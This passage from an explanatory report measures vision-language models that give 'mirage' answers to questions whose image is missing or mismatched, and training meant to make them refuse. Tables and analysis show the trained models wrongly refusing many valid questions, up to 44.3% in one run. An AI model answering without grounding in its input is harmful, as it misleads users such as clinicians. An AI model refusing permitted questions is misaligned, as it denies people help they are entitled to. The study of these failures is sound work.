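| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, and it can easily tell that a street scene doesn't match a question about an X-ray. The hardest case is a wrong image of the same kind, such as a different X-ray, because the model has to notice that the image doesn't show what the question describes. In this case, the training removed only about a third of the mirage answers.

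The last row shows how often the trained models wrongly refused questions with correct images. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirage answers refused the most. In the worst case, one version of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

To find out which part of the training mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples and without the earlier stage.

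| Training examples | Mirage rate on invalid inputs | Refusals on correct images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Correct, black and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

After training on correct images alone, the model answered almost every question, as one would expect if models learn to answer whenever they have never seen a reason to decline. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images didn't teach it to refuse when the image was wrong.

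The experiments support this account better than they support the argument about the loss. The earlier stage was meant to apply that argument by making the model's score depend on having the correct image, but on its own it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. A version closer to the mathematics left the rate about the same. The result about I(A; V | Q) remains correct for the best possible model of each kind, but changing the training in the way it suggests didn't stop the mirage answers.

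A model can also learn to decline without getting better at using images. The trained model scored 56.7% on HallusionBench, against 56.2% before training. On MMStar, which Ahmed and colleagues had not used in training, mirage answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2% but accuracy hardly changed. The judge also made errors. Compared with human labels, it caught nearly all the mirage answers, but only about 60% of the answers it flagged were mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

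Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs with a separate check. Miah and colleagues built one that uses a separate, frozen vision model to measure how well the question matches the image. The strongest version of this check reduced the invalid inputs that the model wrongly answered to between 5.9% and 7.2% of all inputs. Ahmed and colleagues compared a similar check with a Qwen model they had trained. The check matched the trained model's mirage rate of 6.0% at a slightly lower refusal rate, but the trained model answered more valid questions correctly (45.4% against 38.4%). With neither the check nor the training, the model answered 55.2% correctly.

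Whether the training is worth its cost depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Let e be the share of requests with an invalid image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate fell by 35.6 points, from 45.0% to 9.4%, and refusals on valid images rose by 12.2. If a mirage answer is w times as harmful as an unnecessary refusal, the training pays off when

w × 35.6 × e > 12.2 × (1 − e)

If the two are equally harmful, e has to be above about 26%, far more than most services would see. If a mirage answer is ten times as harmful, as it could well be in a hospital, an e of 3.3% is enough. Developers can also shift the balance after training by making the model less likely to begin a response with a refusal. For one version of the model, this cut refusals on valid images from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.
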